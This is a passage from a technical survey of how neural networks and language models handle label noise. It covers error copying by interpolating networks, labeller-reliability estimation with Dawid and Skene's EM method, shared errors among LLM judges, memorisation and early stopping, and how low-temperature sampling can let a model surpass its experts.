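How often models copy label errors depends heavily on whether they interpolate the training labels. A kernel classifier with a complexity penalty and a WideResNet examined partway through training both fitted fewer of the wrong training labels and made correspondingly fewer of the same errors on test images. The patterns of error on the two sets stayed close, so distributional generalization in the broad sense still held, but the models no longer copied errors at the rate found in the labels. Groups of networks that vote on each answer also violate feature calibration, even when every member interpolates, because the vote recovers the plurality label.

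### Evenly spread errors

A year earlier, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, had reported similar behaviour for evenly spread errors, which should cancel out according to the first view. They corrupted the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer residual network on half of the data and tested it on the other half. With 70% of the labels wrong, the network's answers for each class matched the noise matrix, so it was right about 30% of the time.

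They also worked out how often such a network should agree with the noisy test labels. Agreement happens when the network and the label are both right, or both wrong in the same way. For c classes and a noise rate of ε, the probability is

(1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1)

At a noise rate of 70% with ten classes, the formula gives about 14% agreement between the network and the labels, whereas a network that was always right would agree with 30% of them. The measured agreement followed the formula across noise rates but was slightly lower at some of them. *TrustNet* (2020) extends results of this kind to general noise patterns and checks them against experiments in three cases.

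Chen's network did not interpolate at 70% noise. It was trained on randomly shifted and mirrored images and fitted only 58% of the training labels. Copying therefore does not require complete interpolation. However, a 32-layer network trained for a quarter as many passes through the data did better than the theory predicts, which suggests that size and length of training matter.

Rolnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict this, but they gave each image many conflicting labels, and a network that returns one answer per image cannot fit them all. Guan's network had only 32 hidden units, so it was probably too small to memorise 40,000 wrong labels. Neither experiment tested a large network that could fit every error.

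### Whether more data helps

According to the first view, enough data makes up for random errors, but interpolating networks do not seem to benefit in the same way. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classified training methods by what happens to test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest achievable level, catastrophic if it ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if it settles in between, at a level that depends on the noise.

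A WideResNet trained until it fit every label on CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles made more test errors when more of the labels were randomly flipped, and the extra errors persisted as the training set grew. On a two-class version of MNIST, a network trained for one pass through the data was benign, while the same architecture trained until it fit every label was tempered. The limiting behavior in both experiments is extrapolated from large but finite training sets.

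Other papers report similar results. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped was less accurate at the end of training than in the middle, and the difference grew as more labels were flipped. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that overfitting can be tempered in a nonlinear network, though it can also be benign, depending on the problem. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for fully connected networks with binary weights. Mallinar's group points out that many of the earlier proofs of benign overfitting require inputs with more dimensions than there are training examples.

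These results test only part of the conjecture, because they concern the total error rate and not which inputs the network gets wrong. Tempered overfitting is also a weaker claim than the conjecture. It means that random label errors do some lasting damage, whereas a true sampler's error rate would equal the noise rate.

### Minority errors and plurality errors

People often conflate two claims under this view. The first is that an interpolating network, which fits every training label, reproduces even minority errors at about the rate they occur. The second is that any well-trained network reproduces a systematic error when the wrong label is the most common one for that kind of input. The second claim does not require interpolation, because the most probable label is itself wrong.

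Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another with probabilities from 0 to 1, and the two ways of answering predict different error rates on that class:

| Share of the class mislabelled | Errors if the model gives the most probable answer | Errors if it behaves like a sampler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |

The interpolating WideResNet stayed close to the sampler's rate throughout, so when that rate was above one half, the network was more accurate than a model that gives the most probable answer.

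Drory and colleagues' results were much closer to the middle column. They used a validation set to stop training early so that their networks would not memorise wrong labels. When all the wrong labels within each class named the same other class, accuracy held up until the noise rate approached 50%. Then the wrong label became more common than the right one, and the networks learned it instead. In Rolnick's test with one favoured wrong digit, accuracy also fell little until that digit was almost as common a label as the correct one.

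Their experiment with concentrated noise is the clearest test of a fixed relabelling rule. They used a network trained on clean labels to group similar images within each class into clusters, then gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. This corrupted roughly 10% of the data with ten clusters per class and roughly 50% with two. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of corrupted images, so the networks showed no resistance even when only a tenth of the labels were wrong. The clusters came from a network's own internal features, which must have made them easy for another network to recognise. A rule based on something the network could not detect would have looked like random noise.

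A comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers can reconcile the two sets of results. A network stopped early in training resembles a classifier that takes a vote among many similar training images, so a few wrong labels are outvoted. A network trained until it fits every label resembles one that copies the label of the single most similar image, even if that label is wrong. If all the similar images have the same wrong label, both classifiers return it.

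### Why the view extends to language models

A language model is trained to match the distribution of text. Suppose that in some context 70% of writers continue with a true statement and 30% with a false one, and for simplicity that each statement is a single label. As with the mislabelled digits, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so training penalises the model for being more accurate than its text. If the model samples from these probabilities, it will repeat the error about 30% of the time, even if it hasn't interpolated its training data. When a misconception is the most common answer in the text, even the model's most probable answer will be false.

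If a language model can recognise a text's subject, its style or the community it comes from, it can learn the errors typical of that kind of text without repeating them in other kinds.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, applied feature calibration to models whose outputs become training data for later models. In their example, two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which are which. A model that gives the most probable answer labels them all as nurses, which makes the next training set more biased. A model that samples from its predicted probabilities preserves the original proportions. Taori and Hashimoto proved that if each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, the total change in bias never exceeds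 δ(m + k)/m, which is 2δ when m and k are equal.

Their experiments gave mixed support to the idea that ordinary models are this well calibrated. Feedback was stable on CIFAR image classification, but it greatly amplified gender bias in a task of labelling people's roles in photographs, where the models' bias differed from the data's from the start. When language models trained on their own output, toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the models sampled their text than when they used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation.

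In a final experiment, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted a language model to its training text and again generated text with beam search. Toxicity and repetition became significantly more stable. This would be expected if an overfitted model behaves like a sampler even when beam search is used to find the most probable text. But these are general properties of text, so the experiment did not test whether a particular false statement would reappear at its original rate.

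## The view that reliable sources can be told from unreliable ones

Both views so far treat the labels in a dataset as a single pool. But many datasets have labels from several people for each item, and record who gave each label. On the third view, a learner can use these records to work out which labellers are reliable, even without access to the true labels. It can then be more accurate than both the average labeller and the majority vote.

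### Why one labeller can outweigh two

Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes half the time. One labeller is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one question, the first says yes and the other two say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is therefore four times as likely as no, although only one of the three labellers chose it.

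A weighted vote gives the same result. A labeller with accuracy p gets the log-odds weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 2.20 for the first labeller and 0.41 for each of the others. The first labeller's 2.20 beats their combined 0.81. A labeller who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which makes each of their answers count as evidence for the opposite.

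In this example, the majority vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the first labeller, so it is right 90% of the time, the same as the best source. It can be more accurate than the best source when the others are good enough to sometimes overrule it. With one labeller at 90% and three at 80%, the weights are 2.20 and 1.39, so the three overrule the first only when they all agree. The weighted vote is then right 94% of the time.

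### Estimating accuracy without the true labels

The weights depend on accuracies that nobody has measured. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them for patient records in which the true answers are unknown. Their method alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating how reliable each labeller is:

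1. Guess the true label of every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each labeller gave each label to each class. This produces a noise matrix for every labeller, along with the frequency of each class.
3. Go back to each case. For every class it might belong to, multiply the frequency of that class by the matrix entries for the labels that the labellers gave. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1. The new guess is now a set of probabilities, such as 80% yes and 20% no.
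4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. A case that is 80% yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. The table shows the results for the three labellers above, assuming unlimited data and that each labeller is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is correct.

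| Round | Estimated accuracy of the first labeller | Estimated accuracy of each other labeller | Weight of the first | Combined weight of the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 1.52 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 90% | 60% | 2.20 | 0.81 |

The two weaker labellers look much too accurate at first, because their own votes helped decide the guesses. But the first labeller agrees with the majority slightly more often, and this small lead grows. By the sixth round, the first labeller outweighs the other two. The estimates then approach their limits slowly, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the method as "slow but sure".

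### When agreement reveals accuracy

The information comes from how often pairs of labellers agree. In the example, the first labeller agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.16 for each pair that includes the first labeller and 0.04 for the remaining pair. When errors are independent, this difference equals (2p − 1) for one labeller multiplied by (2p − 1) for the other. The first labeller's accuracy p₁ therefore satisfies

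(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9.

Two labellers would not be enough to estimate how accurate each one is, because there are two unknown accuracies and only one rate of agreement. For this reason, *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends three observers in medical studies, and gives an example with three radiologists.

The equation has a second solution, in which 2p₁ − 1 is −0.8. Labellers with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree exactly as often as labellers with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Researchers have to assume something about the labellers to choose between the two solutions. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions: every labeller is right at least half the time, or the average labeller is, or one particular labeller is. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*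 (2016) describes a slightly stricter version, in which the average accuracy must exceed one half by a fixed margin.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could have come from only one set of parameter values. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 whether Dawid and Skene's model was identifiable. Later work, reviewed in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), showed that three labellers are enough to make the model identifiable if they label enough cases in common, their noise matrices are invertible, and their labels are independent once the true class is fixed. The labels then determine all the noise matrices except for the names of the classes, which an analyst can recover by assuming that each labeller is usually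 right.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for questions with three or more possible answers, even the assumption that labellers do better than chance is unnecessary if each labeller's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. At least three labellers must have accuracies that differ from chance, but they may all be worse than chance. This doesn't work with two answers, because labellers who are usually wrong produce the same pattern of labels as labellers who are usually right, with the names of the answers swapped. When there are three answers, labellers who know the correct one all choose it, while those who avoid it divide between the other two, so the patterns differ.

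### Tests on crowds and language models

Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce a comparison on three two-class datasets labelled by paid online workers. Dawid and Skene's method made fewer errors than the majority vote on all of them:

| Dataset | Workers | Majority vote error | Dawid and Skene error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

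Estimating reliability did not always improve accuracy. Three other methods in the same comparison, which use simpler models of the workers, did worse than the majority vote on at least two of the three datasets. One of them had an error rate of 49% on RTE, about the same as guessing.

Rozza and colleagues applied a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model to nine small language models answering 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. The simplified version gives each language model a single accuracy instead of a full noise matrix. The researchers estimated these accuracies from half of the questions without seeing the correct answers, then tested the weighted vote on the other half. The last column covers the one-third of questions on which at least one language model answered correctly but the correct answer did not get a plurality of the votes.

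| Method | All questions | Correct answer without a plurality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 63.0% | 6.2% |
| EM weights, one answer per model | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Equal weights, eight samples per model | 71.4% | 37.2% |
| EM weights, eight samples per model | 76.9% | 55.5% |
| Weights from the correct answers, eight samples per model | 76.2% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 75.0% | – |

(The majority vote gets a few of these questions right by winning ties.)

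The last column is the best evidence that agreement patterns can recover answers that a vote misses. Using the correct answers to set the weights brought no significant advantage. However, EM with one answer per model was less accurate than using the best model alone. With eight samples per model, EM was 2 points better, and most of that gain came from a set of arithmetic problems on which the best model overall was not the best in the group.

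Rozza and colleagues also found that EM can settle on the wrong solution. When they used one answer per model and started EM by assuming that every model was 30% accurate, it gave the strongest models negative weights and got about 9% of questions right. This solution fitted the models' answers better than the useful one, so choosing the solution with the best fit would have selected the wrong one. Starting from 60% avoided the problem. To detect such failures without labels, they suggest measuring how often EM's answers agree with the plurality. This check catches most of them, but it assumes that the plurality is right reasonably often.

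### One output for each doctor

Dawid and Skene's method does not use the item itself. A neural network can learn from both the image and the labellers' identities, as Guan and colleagues showed with eye scans from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors graded each scan on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

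The usual approach is to train a network on each image's average grade. Guan and colleagues instead gave a single network 31 outputs. Thirty of them each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last covered all the other doctors. All the outputs shared the layers that process the image. If a doctor had not graded an image, that image was not used to train the doctor's output.

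In a second stage, they froze the network and learned how much weight each output should have in the final average. For each training image, the target was the average grade from the doctors who had graded it, and the prediction was a weighted average of the outputs for all the other doctors. Training adjusted the weights to bring the prediction closer to the target.

They measured error on 3,547 test images, using the consensus grades of the retinal specialists as the true labels:

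| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| One output, trained on average grades | 23.83% |
| One output, trained on grades corrected by an EM method | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% to 20.83% |

The best network's error rate was 3.25 percentage points lower than the baseline's, a reduction of about a seventh. But 1.97 of those points came from predicting each doctor's label separately and averaging the predictions equally, which involves no judgement about who is reliable. Guan and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the extra information in each training example, since the network has to learn what a particular doctor would say. Learning how much weight to give each doctor added the other 1.28 points.

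Correcting the grades with EM before training, the closest test of Dawid and Skene's approach, barely helped. Part of the reason may be that too few doctors graded each image to give EM much to compare. A similar set of retinal images, described in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), typically had one to three grades per image.

The learned weights can also reflect how the doctors' errors are related, which separate accuracy scores miss. If a doctor's output is about as accurate as the others but makes very different errors, it tends to gain weight because its errors offset theirs. Suppose three outputs are equally accurate, but two of them always make the same error and the third makes independent errors. Scoring them separately would give them equal weights, which would count the shared error twice. The weights that minimise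 squared error are a quarter for each of the two similar outputs and a half for the third. They reduce the average squared error from 5/9 to 1/2 of a single output's.

This benefit depends on the errors being uncommon among the doctors. The weights are fitted to other doctors' grades rather than the truth, so if most doctors make the same mistake, the target contains it too. An output that repeats the mistake will then bring the prediction closer to the target.

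### When labellers share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's method fails in a similar way. Suppose three labellers answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but all get the same 20% wrong because they share a false belief, and a fourth labeller is always right. The majority vote always matches the three's answers, so after one round the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the fourth labeller's at 80%, the reverse of the true figures. These estimates lead to the same guesses again, so the method stops there.

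A better starting guess would not solve this, because the wrong solution fits the assumptions better than the correct one. If three labellers with 80% accuracy made independent errors, they would all be wrong together on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of questions. In this dataset they are all wrong together on 20%. If errors are assumed to be independent, it is far more plausible that one labeller is wrong 20% of the time, and more data strengthens that conclusion.

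The labellers who share an error do not need to be a majority. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and one secretly copies another, the copier and the original agree on every yes-or-no question, whereas two independent labellers would agree on 58%. The model fits this agreement best by treating both as infallible, so its answers are right 70% of the time. A simple majority vote of the five would be right 78% of the time.

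Labellers can also make the same errors without copying, because some items are hard for everyone. Raghu and colleagues show two retinal images that both had a consensus grade of 1, meaning no disease. Every doctor gave the first image that grade, but their grades for the second varied widely. A doctor's chance of error therefore depends on more than the true grade. If one doctor gets an image wrong, the image is probably difficult, and other doctors are more likely to get it wrong too.

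*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a failure of this kind among language models used as judges. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, while the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The paper attributes the loss to highly correlated errors. On another dataset, AlphaNLI, the method did slightly better than the majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%), so correlation does not always make the method worse than voting. Rozza's nine models also shared many errors, but the weights still helped. The models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, which probably made the best ones easier to pick out.

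### Trusted labels and groups of labellers

One remedy is to obtain a few labels known to be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a small number can improve EM's estimates of the noise matrices. In the example with four labellers, an expert who checked one disputed question would find that the fourth labeller was right and the other three wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) using a small trusted set to estimate the accuracy of language-model judges, to find the mistakes they share, and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

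Checking only the questions that labellers disagree on saves effort, but it misses any error that they all make, so the trusted set also needs some questions on which they all agree.

Another remedy is to model groups of labellers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that first groups labellers whose answers are strongly correlated. It then estimates a single answer for each group and combines the groups as if each were one labeller. In a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method were both more accurate when they used the groups than when they ignored them.

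Grouping removes the false confidence that comes from counting the same mistake several times, but it may leave too little evidence to tell who is right. If the three labellers with the false belief become one group, only two independent sources remain. They disagree on 20% of the questions, and their answers don't show which is correct, so the requirement for three sources becomes a requirement for three groups.

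The groups can also be hard to identify in advance. Rozza and colleagues expected that language models with a common origin might share more errors. When two of the language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for related models and 11.6 points for unrelated ones. The researchers then added to their statistical model a shared wrong answer that a whole group could be drawn towards. With eight samples per language model, this lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when they grouped the language models by origin and by 0.4 points when they put all nine in one group.

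## Whether a model gives the most probable answer or a sample

The three views differ on what a trained model outputs, how random real labelling errors are, how independent the label sources are, and whether training itself favours true answers. The model's output matters because giving the most probable answer corrects errors that appear in only a minority of labels, while sampling repeats them. Experiments have produced both behaviours, and the main difference between them seems to be how much the network has memorised individual labels.

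### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorising them image by image. They kept the training settings that they had used for the true labels:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
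| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolutions | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from a thousand classes.

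Memorising labels does not require an enormous network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different inputs with d dimensions. The construction has three steps:

1. Project every input onto a line, so that each becomes a single number and no two are the same. Sort them.
2. Give each input its own hidden unit, which outputs zero for all earlier inputs in the order and a positive number from that input onwards.
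3. Set the output weights in order. Only the first unit is active on the first input, so the first weight alone decides the answer there. The second input activates two units, and the second weight can correct whatever the first unit contributes. The same works for every later input.

For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, this comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

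When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of guessing, as the share of random labels increased. Common ways of discouraging overfitting did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels, but weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

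Ten years later, theorists still accept the result but disagree about what explains it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that guarantees based on a network's architecture alone are usually too weak to explain why networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle why fitting the training data perfectly does so little harm.

### Patterns come before individual errors

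A network that can memorise everything takes time to do so. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained 100 networks for one pass through the data, each from a different random start. With real data, nearly all the networks got the same images right and the same ones wrong, so some images evidently fitted simple patterns that every network learned early. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty.

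Arpit and colleagues then made 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 random and tracked the networks during training. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, and fell as they fitted the rest. The researchers also counted the images whose predicted class they could change by altering the pixels slightly. This count rose sharply as the networks began to fit the random labels, because a network needs much more intricate boundaries between classes to give an image a different label from similar images.

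The change is easiest to see on the mislabelled training images. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, a 34-layer residual network learned from CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, it gave the true label for many of the mislabelled images, although it had seen only the wrong one. By the end of training, it gave the wrong label for them. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) repeated the experiment with 20% of the labels corrupted and found that the network had memorised almost all the wrong labels after 50 passes through the data.

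So one network can behave in both ways at different times, which fits Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that a WideResNet copied fewer label errors partway through training.

### Why early stopping works

Two theoretical results explain why stopping a network before it has memorised its labels can recover the truth.

*Early-Learning Regularization* analyses a linear classifier separating two clusters of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples. At first, every example has about the same influence on the classifier's updates, and most labels are correct, so the average update moves the classifier towards the true boundary. Later, the mislabelled examples dominate and move it in directions unrelated to that boundary. Because the space has so many dimensions, there are enough of these directions for the classifier to memorise every wrong label.

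Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a similar result for a wide network with one hidden layer in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, that all members of a cluster share a true label, and that only a small share of the labels in each cluster are wrong. After a certain number of gradient descent steps, the network gives the true label for every training input, including the mislabelled ones. A small change to the parameters can change the answer for a whole cluster, but the parameters have to move far from their starting values to give one member a different answer from its near-identical neighbours.

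The guarantee is modest because it requires the share of wrong labels in any cluster to be no more than an eighth of the smallest gap between two classes, which the theorem represents as numbers between −1 and 1. That allows a quarter of the labels to be wrong when there are two classes, at −1 and 1, but only one in 36 when there are ten evenly spaced classes. In practice, a network tolerated much more noise. On MNIST, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak replaced half the labels with random ones, which made about 45% of all the labels wrong. A network with 4.8 million parameters, stopped early, gave the true label for nearly all the training images. After 200 passes through the data, the same network had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and was much less accurate.

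The theorem requires only that the wrong labels be a small minority in every cluster, so they need not be random. A labeller who records all barred sevens as fours breaks this condition if barred sevens form their own cluster. The network would then learn the false rule in the early phase, along with the true ones, and stopping early would not remove it.

Instead of stopping training early, *Early-Learning Regularization* keeps a record of the network's earlier predictions for each training image and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with them. For a mislabelled image, these predictions tend to favour the true class, so the term counteracts the wrong label's effect on training. It also sustains the effect of correctly labelled images, which would otherwise fade. In the test with 20% corrupted labels, a network trained this way memorised only a small fraction of the wrong ones.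 Arpit and colleagues compared simpler methods and found that dropout was best at slowing the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones. None of these methods can be expected to help with errors that the network learns early.

### Reconciling the opposed results

Differences in memorisation explain most of the conflict between the first two views. Guan's small network probably could not memorise tens of thousands of separate wrong labels, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal trained a large network until it had memorised every one.

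A small network is one protection, but there are others, and one of them may be better. On MNIST, Arpit and colleagues found that the most accurate network was larger when part of the training data was noise than when none was. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they saw no relationship between size and accuracy.

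Rolnick and colleagues used large networks as well as small ones, so their results need a different explanation. They repeated images with conflicting labels, which no network can fit, but at least on MNIST this does not seem to explain the networks' accuracy. In a control experiment, they put the random labels on other images, each used once. A network could have memorised these labels, yet its accuracy was essentially the same.

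The more likely reason is that training ended, or slowed down, before the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the best results at each noise level. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak trained an MNIST network with the same optimisation method, and it was accurate when stopped early but inaccurate after 200 passes through the data. This is an inference, because Rolnick and colleagues reported test accuracy but not how many wrong labels their networks had fitted. They also did not run the control on CIFAR-10, where large networks memorise labels easily.

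### Samplers can be good teachers

A network that has memorised its labels still contains information about the true labels, and other networks can learn from it. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) prove in *Knowledge Distillation* that a sampler can be a good teacher even though it is a poor classifier.

A simple case shows why networks trained on limited data might become samplers. Suppose all the examples have the same input, and 55% of the labels are "yes" and 45% "no". A method that copies the label of one randomly chosen example is a perfect sampler after seeing a single label, but learning that "yes" is more common takes on the order of 100 labels, by the inverse-square law.

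Kaplun and colleagues prove that a neural network is a sampler if it takes a single number as input, has unlimited width, and has the smallest weights that fit every training label. Such a network draws straight lines between neighbouring training points. If two neighbours have the labels 1 and −1, the line crosses zero halfway between them, so any input between them gets the label of the nearer one. The network is therefore equivalent to a nearest-neighbour classifier, the one method for which Nakkiran and Bansal had a proof. Without the limit on the weights, a network could fit each wrong label with an extremely narrow spike and give the right answer everywhere else, so fitting every label does not by itself force a network to repeat the errors elsewhere.

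If networks that act as samplers make their errors on different inputs, a majority vote removes most of the errors. For example, if eleven networks each misclassify 20% of images independently, the majority is wrong on only about 1.2%. Running many networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so Kaplun and colleagues used the networks to label new images and trained a single student on those labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent noise, where, for example, a fifth of the cats were labelled as dogs. The teachers were 18-layer residual networks, and the students learned from CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million similar images.

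| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images |
| --- | --- |
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one picked at random to label each image | 90.0% |
| Student trained on the vote of ten teachers | 90.2% |
| Student trained on the vote of ten teachers that had clean labels | 93.4% |

Picking a teacher at random leaves all the errors in the student's training labels, but the student still did almost as well as it did with the vote. It learned from so many images that it could average over the errors itself, as the first view predicts. Even a student trained by a single teacher was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than that teacher.

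The teachers were not fully independent, because Kaplun and colleagues found it more effective to train them on overlapping data, or on the same data from different random starting points, than on separate datasets. The teachers were therefore trained on many of the same wrong labels, but the vote still removed most of the noise. The method works only if the true label is the most common one for each kind of input. If 60% of the cats had been labelled as dogs, the vote would have labelled cats as dogs more consistently.

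### Why matching the experts is not enough

Generative models, which produce text or other sequences, often sample from the probabilities they have learned, so they can repeat errors without having memorised any.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ask when such a model can outperform every expert who produced its training data. They first prove that it cannot do so by matching them. Suppose k experts all answer the same questions equally often, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability pᵢ(y|x). With unlimited data, cross-entropy training leads to the average of the experts:

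p(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(y|x)

Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to question x. A model's expected score R is the average, over questions, of the sum of p(y|x) · r(x, y) over all answers. Because the probabilities enter this sum linearly, the score of the average is the average of the scores:

R(p) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(pᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(pᵢ)

A model trained on three experts who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 70% of the time.

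The proof fails if the experts answer different questions. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each know everything about their own field and get half the questions in the other field right. If both answer all the questions, each is right 75% of the time, and so is a model that matches them. If each answers only questions in their own field, the data contains no errors and the model is right every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that uneven sampling of this kind might let a model surpass its experts, but they leave it for later work.

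### Low temperature as a vote

A model can also surpass its experts if it adjusts the learned probabilities before sampling. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the sampling temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable answer approaches 1. *Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula in its proof, with the same limit.

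Suppose two chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, which is different for each player. Averaged over the two players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%.

| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

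The low-temperature model always finds a move that each player usually misses. This works only because the players make different mistakes, which leaves each blunder less probable than the good move. If both made the same blunder, it would have a probability of 60%, and lowering the temperature would make the model blunder every time. A low-temperature model trained on just one of these players would also blunder every time.

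Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most probable answer does. Both beat the best expert with a single expert who is right except for random errors, and with a group of specialists. Suppose ten experts each know a different one of ten subjects perfectly and guess evenly among four answers in the others. Each is right 32.5% of the time across all subjects. For every question, the correct answer has an average probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%, so a low-temperature model gets everything right.

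At a temperature near zero, a model that generates a sequence picks the most probable symbol at each step, which may not produce the most probable sequence. If 40% of players open with e4, 30% with Nf3 and 30% with Nc3, a model that writes moves character by character gives "N" a probability of 60% as the first character. It therefore never plays e4, although e4 is the most common move.

A low temperature also cannot undo memorisation. When a network has been trained until it labels 30% of new cats as objects, "object" is already its most probable answer for those cats, and recovering the correct label takes a vote among several networks. The chess models described next are less likely to have this problem. Each processed about 12.5 billion characters, or 250 per parameter, so it probably could not store many individual moves.

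### The chess test

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. It never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The researchers capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model, so they could compare each model with the best player in its training data.

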